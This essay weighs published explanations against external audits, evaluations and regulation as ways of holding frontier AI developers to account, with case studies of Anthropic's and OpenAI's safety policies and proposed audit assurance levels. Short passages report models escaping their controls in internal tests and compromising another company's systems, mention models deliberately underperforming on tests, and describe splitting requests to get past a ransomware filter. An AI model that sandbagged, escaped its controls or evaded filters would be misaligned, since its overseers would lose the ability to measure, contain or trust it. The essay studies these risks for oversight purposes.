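# Public explanation and external oversight of AI companies: can one replace the other?

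## What accountability involves and what AI companies publish

Public justification and external oversight are two ways to keep a check on the companies that build advanced AI. In public justification, a company publishes its reasons for a decision. In external oversight, people the company does not control examine it through audit, evaluation, investigation or regulation. Both matter most for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because much of what could go wrong with those models is visible only from inside the company. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI publish safety policies and test results, and some have begun to give outsiders access. The question is whether a company that explains a decision in public has been held to account for it.

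### Explaining, questioning, facing consequences

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor owes an account. This definition, which writers on AI have since borrowed, is narrower than the word's use in everyday politics, where it can mean openness, fairness or good government in general. Accountability in Bovens's sense has three steps. First, the actor informs the forum about its conduct and, particularly after a failure, explains and justifies it. Second, the forum questions the actor about whether the information is adequate or the conduct legitimate. Third, the forum passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

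Bovens attached conditions to these steps. The actor must feel obliged to come forward, so an account does not qualify if the actor was free to withhold it or to choose its contents. The explanation must go to a particular forum rather than to the world at large. Consequences need only be possible. A parliament that questions a minister, approves of the answers and imposes no consequences has still held the minister to account, because it could have imposed them. The consequences range from fines and criminal penalties to career damage from bad publicity, and the forum need not impose them itself. An audit office, for example, exposes waste and leaves parliament to apply the pressure. On this definition, transparency is necessary for accountability but not sufficient, since information can be open to everyone without any particular body examining it.

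Scholars disagree about how much the last step should include. Lindberg (2013), as reported in *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025), takes the narrowest view, in which the only sanction that belongs to accountability is a penalty for failing to answer the forum's questions properly. In this sense, a regulator would be enforcing accountability if it fined a company for ignoring a request for test results, but not if it fined the company for releasing a dangerous model. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on large language models, requires an element that Bovens does not, namely standards against which the forum can judge the conduct. This creates a difficulty in the case of AI companies, because the most detailed standards are often the ones the companies wrote for themselves.

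In *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability* (2007), the political scientist Jonathan Fox drew two further distinctions that help with partial cases. In his terms, transparency is clear when an institution releases reliable information about its decisions and their results, and opaque when the information is unreliable or does not reveal how the institution behaves in practice. Accountability is soft when the institution only has to answer for itself (answerability), and hard when someone can also impose sanctions because its conduct or its account was inadequate. Fox also warned that publicity works through shame, which has little effect on the shameless.

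### An early release

Suppose a developer has promised to spend six weeks testing each new model for its ability to help with biological weapons. In the third week, a competitor launches a stronger product. The developer releases its own model the next day. No law governs the release, and the developer publishes a long post arguing that the results so far were not alarming, that the remaining tests would probably have confirmed them, and that a delay would have let a less careful firm take the market.

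The developer has explained its conduct, which is most of Bovens's first step, but nobody could have required it to publish the post or said what the post had to contain. The post would be clear in Fox's sense if it listed the tests that ran, their results and the tests that did not run, and opaque if it only said that early results looked good.

Questioning is mostly missing, because the developer can ignore questions from journalists and researchers. Readers can form an opinion, but only from material the developer selected, and none of them has the job of reaching a verdict. Customers may leave, employees may resign, and the press may be harsh. Bovens would count such informal consequences if a forum's judgement caused them, but here they depend on whether enough people notice and care. The developer has perhaps been transparent, and if it chooses to answer questions, it comes close to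 soft accountability. It has not been accountable in the full sense, and it would also fail Lindberg's narrower test, since nobody can penalise a refusal to answer.

If the developer instead had to send the same post to a regulator that could demand the test results and impose a fine, every step of accountability would be in place.

A company can also try to build the missing forum itself, since Bovens allows for voluntary obligations. Meta did this for its social networks with the Oversight Board, which rules on disputes over content. A founding member of the Board reports in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* that the Board's rulings on individual cases bind the company; Meta restored an anti-scam video from the Taiwanese authorities after the Board overruled its removal. The Board's broader recommendations are not binding, and Meta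 is its only funder. Boards with less power have done worse. *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* (Percy and d'Avila Garcez, 2026) describes panels of external observers that could not change anything inside AI companies and whose members went public with their concerns instead, further alienating the insiders.

### What developers publish

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Developers write these frameworks before the models they will apply to, and revise them from time to time. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions from the twelve developers that had issued one after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, under names such as Preparedness Framework (OpenAI) and Frontier Safety Framework (Google DeepMind). Publication was voluntary at first but is now partly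 required by law, which is called mandated disclosure. California requires large developers to publish a framework and, within thirty days of any material change, to publish the new text with a justification. Readers can check the wording and compare it with later releases, but they cannot see whether the promised tests took place. Checking the wording also takes care, because Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced with altered text under the same web address or version label.

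A developer writes a system card to accompany a model's release. The card reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards, sometimes with results from outside testers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed current practice and found that developers often leave out the methods and sometimes do not name the testers. The contents also vary by company. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compared recent documentation and judged OpenAI's for GPT-5 to have the most extensive safety evaluations, while xAI's for Grok 4.1 concentrated on refusals, resistance to attack and dual-use risk. Across 100 model cards, an older and usually shorter format, technical categories appeared more than 90% of the time, while safety-critical ones often appeared less than half the time.

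Anyone with access to a released model can rerun a public benchmark and compare the score with the one in the model card. Outsiders can't check an internal test this way if the developer does not describe the procedure. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found this problem even among models whose trained parameters anyone can download. Their developers often warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without giving a test protocol or the failures they observed. California's legislature included in its reasons for the new law a finding that not every developer's voluntary reporting was "consistent and sufficient", in a passage that *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) reproduces.

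A risk report is a developer's periodic written argument about how much danger its models pose and why. Readers can check the reasoning, but the evidence may have been redacted, or removed before publication. Anthropic's August 2026 report has a public and a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares their estimates of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that a figure above two was plausible. The two statements are compatible, but only the private one shows how close the estimate was to two. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, saw the private version for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's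 Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models concerned was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

More access would not resolve every question about AI risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control.

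Developers write incident accounts after something has gone wrong, largely from their own records, and outside readers can check them only where somebody else has evidence of the same event. Anthropic's threat intelligence reports are a related type, covering misuse that the company says it disrupted. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) says the September 2026 report described a domestic surveillance system in Mali that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic intends these reports for governments, security teams and other developers, who may be able to act on them. Allison-Hope and Wallace want companies to ask whom each publication is for and which decision it might inform, which is close to Bovens's requirement that an account be given to a particular forum.

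Developers also publish posts explaining reversals, usually when they loosen or drop a commitment, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its Responsible Scaling Policy. Readers can compare the old and new texts to see whether the company mentioned every change. Zhu did so for eight revisions. The developers' accounts failed to identify 64% of the material changes, or 30% if a vague mention of the commitment or its type is enough. Google DeepMind, for example, announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels while removing the example of a doubling from its threshold for AI-accelerated research. xAI published no account of any of the four revisions that Zhu traced. Language models did much of the coding and disagreed mainly over what counts as a partial mention, so the gap between 64% and 30% matters as much as either figure. By either measure, a post can fully justify a policy change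 and still leave readers unsure what changed.

### Who examines developers from outside

External oversight takes several forms, which differ most in what the examiner can compel.

| Form | Who does it | What they see | What they can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | A specialist firm or non-profit, usually under contract to the company | Non-public records, systems and staff, as far as the contract allows | Nothing on their own authority; a contract or statute must oblige the company |
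| Third-party evaluation | Research organisations and government institutes | Often only the model, as a customer would use it; sometimes early versions or internal documents | Usually nothing |
| Incident investigation | A safety board, an agency, or the parties to a lawsuit | Records and witnesses connected with one event | Documents and testimony, where the law gives that power |
| Regulation | An agency or public prosecutor applying a statute | What the statute makes the company file, and what the agency can demand | Reports, publication or changes of conduct, with fines or other penalties behind them |

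An audit uses non-public information to check a company's claims or practices against stated criteria. Brundage and colleagues, who advocate auditing, wrote that frontier AI auditing as they define it did not yet exist at the end of 2025, though they counted METR's review of an earlier Anthropic risk report among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. In September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic then agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The auditors have no binding deadline to finish their work, and the audit criteria are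 also unsettled. OpenAI said in September that the largest AI companies were working on a standards body, according to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026).

In third-party evaluation, an organisation other than the developer tests a model or assesses its risks. This can improve a product even when the evaluator cannot compel the developer to act. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government institutes found safety problems before release, which the developers then fixed. Most evaluators do not get access before release, and those who do depend on the terms the company offers. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR reviewed another section of Anthropic's August report (2026), the company had the right to veto publication but did not use it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they would welcome evaluators working inside the company.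 The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes a letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for the arrangement.

In aviation, where incident investigation is more familiar, the US National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena records after a crash, although it cannot fine anyone. With AI, courts do some of this work, since the parties to a lawsuit can obtain documents that a company would not publish. OpenAI faced 38 lawsuits in a US federal court in November 2026, according to CIVICUS Lens' *Without legal requirements, safeguards depend largely on each company’s policies* (2026). One came from the government of British Columbia, which accuses the company of failing to warn police about a user who later committed a mass shooting. The US Federal Trade Commission can also order companies to answer its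 questions, and it has opened such an inquiry into consumer chatbots, as BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) notes.

Regulators can compel the most, within the limits of their statutes. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories must send each update of their safety framework to the EU's AI Office within five business days. California penalises developers that fail to report critical safety incidents, but *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) observes that the state has created no new liability for the harm itself. Governments also examine models under voluntary arrangements, such as the framework set up by a US executive order of June 2026 for developers to offer officials early access to certain models. BBB National Programs, which has a stake in the matter because it runs industry self-regulation schemes,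 argued that such voluntary review lets governments and developers exchange information but does not amount to accountability. Accountability, it argued, also needs standards and an independent way to compare a company's conduct with its commitments.

### Three positions and five questions

Some people think published reasons should be the main check on AI companies, because anyone can read and criticise those reasons. Others would rely mainly on independent auditors and evaluators, who can examine what the public cannot see. A third group wants binding rules and penalties, because a company can otherwise ignore both its critics and its auditors.

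Five questions divide them. Does having to explain a decision change it? Can outsiders tell whether a company's account is true? Who chooses the reviewers, pays them and limits what they may see and publish? What happens when someone finds a company's account inadequate? And do the overseers also owe the public an explanation of their own decisions?

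## The case for public explanation as the main check

People who would rely mainly on published reasons argue that nobody yet knows enough to write good fixed rules for frontier AI. A company that promises a particular safeguard three years ahead is guessing which dangers its models will pose and which defences will work. If it guesses wrong, it must either put its effort into the wrong safeguard or break its promise. A strict promise can also distort the tests it depends on. If a developer has promised to stop training once a model can help an amateur build a biological weapon, everyone who designs or interprets the tests knows that finding this ability would halt training. The results are rarely clear enough to stop them from concluding that the model lacks it. A company that only has to publish its estimate of the danger has less to lose by reporting a high one.

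Publication also lets more people criticize a company than other checks do. An auditor needs a contract and a regulator needs a statute, but Zhu needed only the published texts to find commitments that developers had silently dropped. Companies sometimes respond to such criticism. In April 2026, Anthropic reworded its main safety policy after readers pointed out that the threshold for AI-accelerated research was unclear, though it said the new wording did not significantly change the substance.

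Companies can also start publishing before any law requires it. Anthropic issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, more than two years before California's disclosure law took effect. Legislators can then learn from the published record which risks companies identified and which safeguards they found practical.

This argument doesn't require much trust in the companies. When a company publishes its reasons, employees, customers and officials have something specific to challenge. On this view, that is worth more than a promise the company can withdraw. Anthropic withdrew such a promise in February 2026 and offered more explanation in its place.

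### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If a model reached a certain capability, such as giving real help with biological weapons, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards in place, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If the safeguards were not ready, it would pause. Anthropic activated the third level, ASL-3, in May 2025, but had left the fourth and fifth largely undefined.

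Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) said in its announcement that the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing these tests did not show that the risk was high, and laboratory trials took so long that stronger models had appeared by the time they finished. Anthropic added that governments had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to meet the higher levels alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which describes its top standard for protecting a model's trained parameters from theft as "currently not possible".

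Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) added the argument that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

The new policy separates Anthropic's own commitments, which hold regardless of what competitors do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. The ASL-3 protections remain a commitment, while tougher demands, such as security against state-backed thieves, became recommendations. For models above a very high capability threshold, Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead over every competitor, or if there is strong evidence that all the relevant competitors have contained catastrophic risk while Anthropic has not matched them. Anthropic says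 it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition is met.

### What Anthropic publishes instead

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals for security, safeguards, policy and alignment (getting models to behave as their developers intend). The company describes the goals as ambitious but achievable, says they are not "hard commitments", and publicly grades its own progress. It also says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it can't reach it. One early goal was to develop an automated way of attacking its own systems that finds more weaknesses than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme. Another was to keep a central record of all critical development work and use AI to search it for suspicious behaviour by staff or models.

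On 2 April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had met two goals by launching a set of unconventional security research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. It then replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for running them. The two goals it met were among the easier ones on the list, so these results give little idea of how Anthropic will behave when it is about to miss a hard one.

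Risk reports matter more. In them, Anthropic must set out every three to six months the threats it considered, its test results, its safeguards, its view of the overall risk, and why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. It must also say where its practice has departed from the previous report and which roadmap goals it missed. The reports cover released models, as well as internal models that pose significantly greater risks.

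The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally approve each report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it if the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that other developers are imposing similar risks anyway. The Trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who choose some of its directors. If Anthropic relies heavily on this argument and also judges the industry-wide risk to be high, it must compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. The company can now proceed despite risk that was supposed to stop it under the old policy, as long as it explains itself and persuades its own governing bodies.

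Anthropic may redact the public version for reasons including legal duties, trade secrets, public safety and privacy. It revised the rules on redaction and review several times in the following months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

| Rule | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Redactions | Aim to minimise them | Also disclose that each one exists, and aim to give a brief reason |
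| Staff who see the full report | Everyone with regular clearance | At least 200 employees; others with regular clearance see a minimally redacted version |
| What requires an external review | A "highly capable" model together with a "significantly redacted" report | The same, or a request from the Trust |
| Who chooses the reviewers | Anthropic, after consulting its board and the Trust | Anthropic, after consulting its board and with the Trust's approval |
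| What makes a model "highly capable" | It could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | It could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation |

The Trust gained its powers over external review in April 2026, along with a right to regular briefings. The review powers matter because the original trigger for an outside review was narrow. A report counts as significantly redacted if an outside safety researcher, reading only the public version, could not judge whether to agree with its conclusions. Even such a report did not require an outside review unless the model was also highly capable. The Trust can now ask for a review at any capability level, although the review may be private.

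The capability threshold remains very high. A doubled rate means making two years of progress, at the earlier rate, in one year. If better hardware and methods normally multiply the effective scale of training by 9 each year, a doubled rate would multiply it by 81, because progress compounds. In July, Anthropic also decided that it would not regard the threshold as crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down enough to keep the overall pace steady, because progress might continue on its existing trend. Readers can see and dispute this decision, but Anthropic both writes the definition and applies it.

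The rules for choosing reviewers are stricter. Reviewers must have expertise in testing for dangerous capabilities, and they should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The individual reviewers and their superiors also can't be related to, live with or be romantically involved with anyone at the company. Anthropic asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days, including their view of the redactions, and lets them criticise the company as long as they don't reveal confidential information. It calls the process an experiment, and METR has reviewed its reports on that basis.

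### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea of such policies in 2023 and now works at Anthropic, led the development of version 3.0. He bases his defence of it on what he saw inside the company. He thought the old policy had worked well in one area, stopping people from tricking models into helping with chemical and biological weapons. That required cooperation from many teams with other priorities, including teams that run the production systems, deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked, or grant exemptions. The policy gave these teams a common target that they could reach.

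Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to protect the models from state-backed attackers by then without a pause that might last for years or restrictions with much the same effect.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly measures or a pause. Karnofsky expected reports to be more honest once a finding of high risk no longer had consequences that the report writers considered disastrous.

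He also thought that if one company paused, it would look alarmist and its rivals would find it easier to recruit and raise money. He accepted that pausing alone might one day be right, but doubted that anyone could specify the circumstances in advance.

Karnofsky offered some evidence that publication itself affects decisions. He said that after Anthropic published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025, colleagues considering a change often remarked that they would have to explain it in the next update. He thought this discouraged, but did not rule out, changes that increased risk. His account is useful because he was there, but he helped write the report, and outsiders cannot trace the remarks to particular decisions.

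### The objection that Anthropic withdrew a promise when it became costly

Critics who debated the change with Karnofsky online replied that a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company. One said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, like Ulysses tied to the mast. Others said people had made career decisions based on it. They argued that if the company could rewrite the commitment whenever its leaders disliked the result, it had never been a commitment. One critic added that risk reports do not stop a company from training and releasing stronger models, which is what it most wants to do.

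Karnofsky answered that METR's original description of these policies had allowed for an exception if less careful developers rushed ahead, and that he had always expected such a new kind of policy to change a lot. He said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, or who had relied on it. He had begun pushing for the revision in February 2025 and it took a year, so the company could hardly change the policy at will. But he wished the original policy had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment.

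Williams and Freund trace the exception through the earlier versions of Anthropic's policy. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor on the way to causing a global catastrophe. The second version widened this to any competitor that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. So the old promise was always conditional, but METR had wanted any company that used the exception to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic rewrote the policy before it had to make any such announcement. Karnofsky thought that waiting would not obviously have been wrong, but that the old thresholds would have kept distorting the company's priorities and risk assessments.

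Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of the change and became more positive. They thought Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They preferred the last option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They still saw a loss, because breaking the promise would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, while a report that admits to unacceptable risk but defends the release will not cause the same alarm. They also complained that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggested minimum spending on safety and board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. The April revision, which came after they wrote, gave the Trust new powers that met part of their complaint about external review.

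The argument about incentives is the strongest part of Karnofsky's case, but it also applies to version 3.0. The automatic requirement for external review and the remaining promises to delay take effect only if Anthropic concludes that a model is highly capable. Anthropic therefore still has an incentive to avoid that conclusion, although an outside review would be a much smaller burden than a pause.

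### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI kept its requirements and stated the terms on which it might relax them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* distinguishes High capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, from Critical capability, which could open new ones. If another developer releases or develops a system at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that type of risk. It must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

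OpenAI introduced this clause in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), by saying that it "may adjust our requirements", and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that sentence. The next sentence of the announcement gives conditions that make the clause much narrower than the phrase suggests. The conditions also give readers a specific event to look for, since OpenAI's requirements stand until it announces a change. Anthropic, by contrast, has to explain its decisions at regular intervals, whether or not it has relaxed anything.

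However, OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions are met, and to do so it needs to know about safeguards that a competitor may not have published. Requiring OpenAI to have stronger safeguards than a competitor is also not much of a limit if the competitor's are very weak. The condition on overall risk is more demanding, but a company could argue that its own release would add little risk because the competitor has already made the danger available.

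The adjustment clause may not survive in this form. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework after its models escaped their controls during internal tests and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified Astra as the company's first model with Critical capability, in cybersecurity, and still linked to the April 2025 framework. The adjustment clause therefore seems to have been in force when OpenAI reached its highest level of concern.

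### Disclosure as the first stage of regulation

Both companies have also argued for transparency as a starting point for governments. Anthropic said that the roadmap's "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals borrow from the transparency approach it has championed in legislation. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments agree on basic safeguards now, learn from experience and strengthen the rules as models improve. Its first step goes beyond disclosure, combining common rules on transparency and accountability with public institutions that can test models before release. Karnofsky gave a political reason for going in stages, saying that legislators find it much easier to require something companies already do.

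The first stage has largely gone to plan. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and say these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The second stage is less evident. Karnofsky did not think governments had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under set conditions. The EU's code of practice is a partial exception. Its signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable, but they judge this themselves. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was obliged, by its own reasoning, to push harder for regulation, because a company that cannot act safely alone needs rules that bind its competitors.

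Anthropic does not present public explanation as permanent. It thinks the best system would probably have third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. The argument for going in stages does not determine when third parties should take on that role. Meanwhile, to meet their legal obligations, OpenAI has written a separate Frontier Governance Framework and Anthropic a separate Frontier Compliance Framework.

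### Accountability for reasonableness

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed a well-known defence of public reason-giving in the 1990s, for American health insurers. An insurer cannot pay for every treatment, and reasonable people disagree about which ones it should refuse. Daniels and Sabin argued that its decisions could still be legitimate if it reached them through a fair process, which they called accountability for reasonableness. Their process has four conditions:

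- **Publicity:** the insurer makes its decisions and the reasons for them public.
- **Relevance:** the reasons are ones that people looking for fair terms of cooperation would accept as relevant, such as evidence that a treatment does not work.
- **Appeal:** people can challenge a decision, and the insurer can revise it in the light of new evidence or arguments.
- **Enforcement:** voluntary or public regulation makes sure that the insurer meets the other three conditions.

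Anthropic and OpenAI come closest to meeting the publicity condition. Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, and OpenAI says it will publish its reasoning for major deployments. Both allow themselves redactions, and an important redaction can leave readers unable to assess the conclusion.

Relevance is harder to judge. Evidence about what a model can do is clearly relevant. It is less clear that people exposed to a risk should accept, as a reason for imposing it, that a competitor would have done so anyway. They might if they were convinced that a pause would leave them in more danger, but that depends on a forecast about competitors from a company that gains by going ahead. The policies do not give those people a say in whether the reason is good.

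The policies fall well short of the appeals process that Daniels and Sabin wanted, in which a patient whose insurer had refused a treatment could bring new evidence and have the insurer reconsider. Employees of both companies can report suspected violations, and Anthropic promises to protect those who do from retaliation. An external reviewer can record disagreement with a risk report, and the Trust can ask for a review. A biologist who thinks that Anthropic has underestimated a risk can publish an objection, but the company has not committed to answering it.

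Anthropic partly meets the enforcement condition, because Daniels and Sabin accept voluntary regulation. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether the company followed the policy's main procedures, though not whether its decisions were sound. Anthropic can change those procedures with its own board's approval, after consulting the Trust.

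## The case for independent audit and evaluation

Supporters of independent auditing point out that readers usually can't check the evidence behind a company's published reasons. Brundage and colleagues make the fullest case for auditing in *Frontier AI Auditing*, arguing that many of the facts needed to check a frontier developer's claims should stay confidential. A full description of a filter against requests about biological weapons, for example, would help people get around it. Other facts are trade secrets, or mean little to anyone who isn't an expert in testing AI models.

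The company's own staff have the access and the expertise, but they are under pressure from launch dates and competitors. Outside researchers have no stake in the launch, but they typically see only what a customer sees. An independent auditor would examine the confidential evidence and publish a conclusion. Investors already rely on this arrangement when they buy shares in a company without reading its ledgers.

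Brundage and colleagues expect confidential information to matter more over time. Developers may keep some dangerous systems for internal use or for selected customers, so that outsiders cannot test them. Developers may also publish less about their safeguards as criminals and governments misuse AI more. Future models may deliberately do badly in tests, which would make their answers a poorer guide to what they can do.

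Auditors who work with several developers could also compare their safeguards and spread the better methods. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most of this work under public supervision, because governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists. They also don't want any single institution to control AI oversight.

In Bovens's terms, an audit improves the information about a company and makes someone responsible for questioning the company and reaching a verdict. Others have to impose the consequences. For example, customers can refuse to buy an unaudited model, insurers can charge more to cover one, and legislators can make audits compulsory, as Illinois has done with annual audits from 2028.

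### How an audit would work

The auditor and the company first agree on the scope of the audit. Brundage and colleagues list four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, theft of or tampering with models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. For each kind, the auditor checks the company's claims and compares its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

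They want the audit to cover the whole company, because an auditor who assesses one system correctly can still misjudge the overall danger. A developer may run dozens of versions of a model, some with weaker filters for particular customers. It may protect its public product well but its training servers badly, so a thief could steal the model and run it without any filters. The auditor should also be free to widen the scope after finding something unexpected.

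Auditors need access to a version of the company's model without its safeguards, to find out the worst it could do. They also need incident reports, meeting notes and records of decisions to see how the company behaves in practice, and interviews with staff to fill the gaps. To protect secrets, they can work on the company's premises or on laptops that it issues and monitors, as advisers do when one company considers buying another. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should count that against it.

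The auditor then gathers evidence with tests it chooses itself. Ideally it writes down the questions, the measurements and the standard for success before it sees any results, so that nobody can adjust them afterwards. The company must not read, keep or train on the test questions without permission. The auditor also confirms that the system it tested is the one customers use, and keeps records detailed enough for another auditor to repeat the work.

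The company sees the draft findings and can correct errors or offer further evidence. The auditor records any objections and its replies to them, and an arbitrator settles any remaining disputes. The company can also fix a problem before publication, so the auditor may have found problems even if the final report is favourable.

The final report states the scope, anything the auditor left out and why, the level of confidence, the conclusions, the reasoning and the recommended repairs. The board, senior executives and sometimes regulators receive the full report. The public gets a summary, which the company may write if the auditor attests that it is fair. The conclusions lapse if the conditions they depend on change, for example if the company replaces the model or loosens a filter.

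### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), to make clear how much an audit's conclusion depends on trusting the company.

| Level | Time | What the auditor can use | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through the interface that customers' software uses, with filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; some internal information about that system | Dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
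| AAL-2, moderate | Months, at least | Partial access to the internals of key models; samples of logs; records of computing use and decisions; staff across several departments | Sloppy practice; selective reporting of good results; departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision; continuous monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting; undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion among several parties; compromised hardware |
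| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Records that reveal tampering; inspections at short notice; several independent audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading detection; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

At AAL-1, the auditor largely takes the company's word for whatever it cannot test. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence but still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it. At AAL-3, the auditor mostly stops assuming this, but a reader who thought the company would exploit every weakness in the audit still would not rely on the result when the stakes were very high. Brundage and colleagues compare AAL-4, which is meant for such readers, to the verification of arms control treaties, and suggest that the United States and China might need it to check each other's compliance with an AI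 safety agreement.

They recommend AAL-1 for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. In January 2026, they thought AAL-2 would be practical by the middle of that year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon. They estimated, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. These are small sums for a company that spends billions on computing, so expertise and access are likely to be scarcer than money.

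### One claim at two levels

Suppose a developer says that its safeguards stop its model from helping users write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

An AAL-1 auditor spends three weeks on the claim and writes 200 requests that the developer has never seen. The model gives usable help with 150 of them when the filters are off and with four when they are on. The auditor reports that the safeguards stopped nearly all of its requests in three weeks of testing. This is stronger evidence for the claim than the developer's own test, because the developer could not prepare for the requests. However, the auditor has only the developer's word that every customer gets the same model with the same filters.

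An AAL-2 auditor spends five months. It reruns some of the developer's internal tests and learns that the developer had published the best of five results. It tries harder to get past the filters, splitting each task across several innocent-looking conversations, and now gets usable help with 30 of the 200 tasks. From the logs and interviews, it discovers that one large customer has a version without the filters, which had kept interrupting its legitimate security work. The developer adds other safeguards for this customer before publication. The auditor's report supports a narrower claim, that the safeguards stop simple requests but not a patient attacker.

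The auditor reached a different conclusion with the extra months mostly because it could look beyond the model. But if the developer had kept the unfiltered version out of its records and told staff not to mention it, an AAL-2 auditor would probably have missed it.

### AVERI and its pilot

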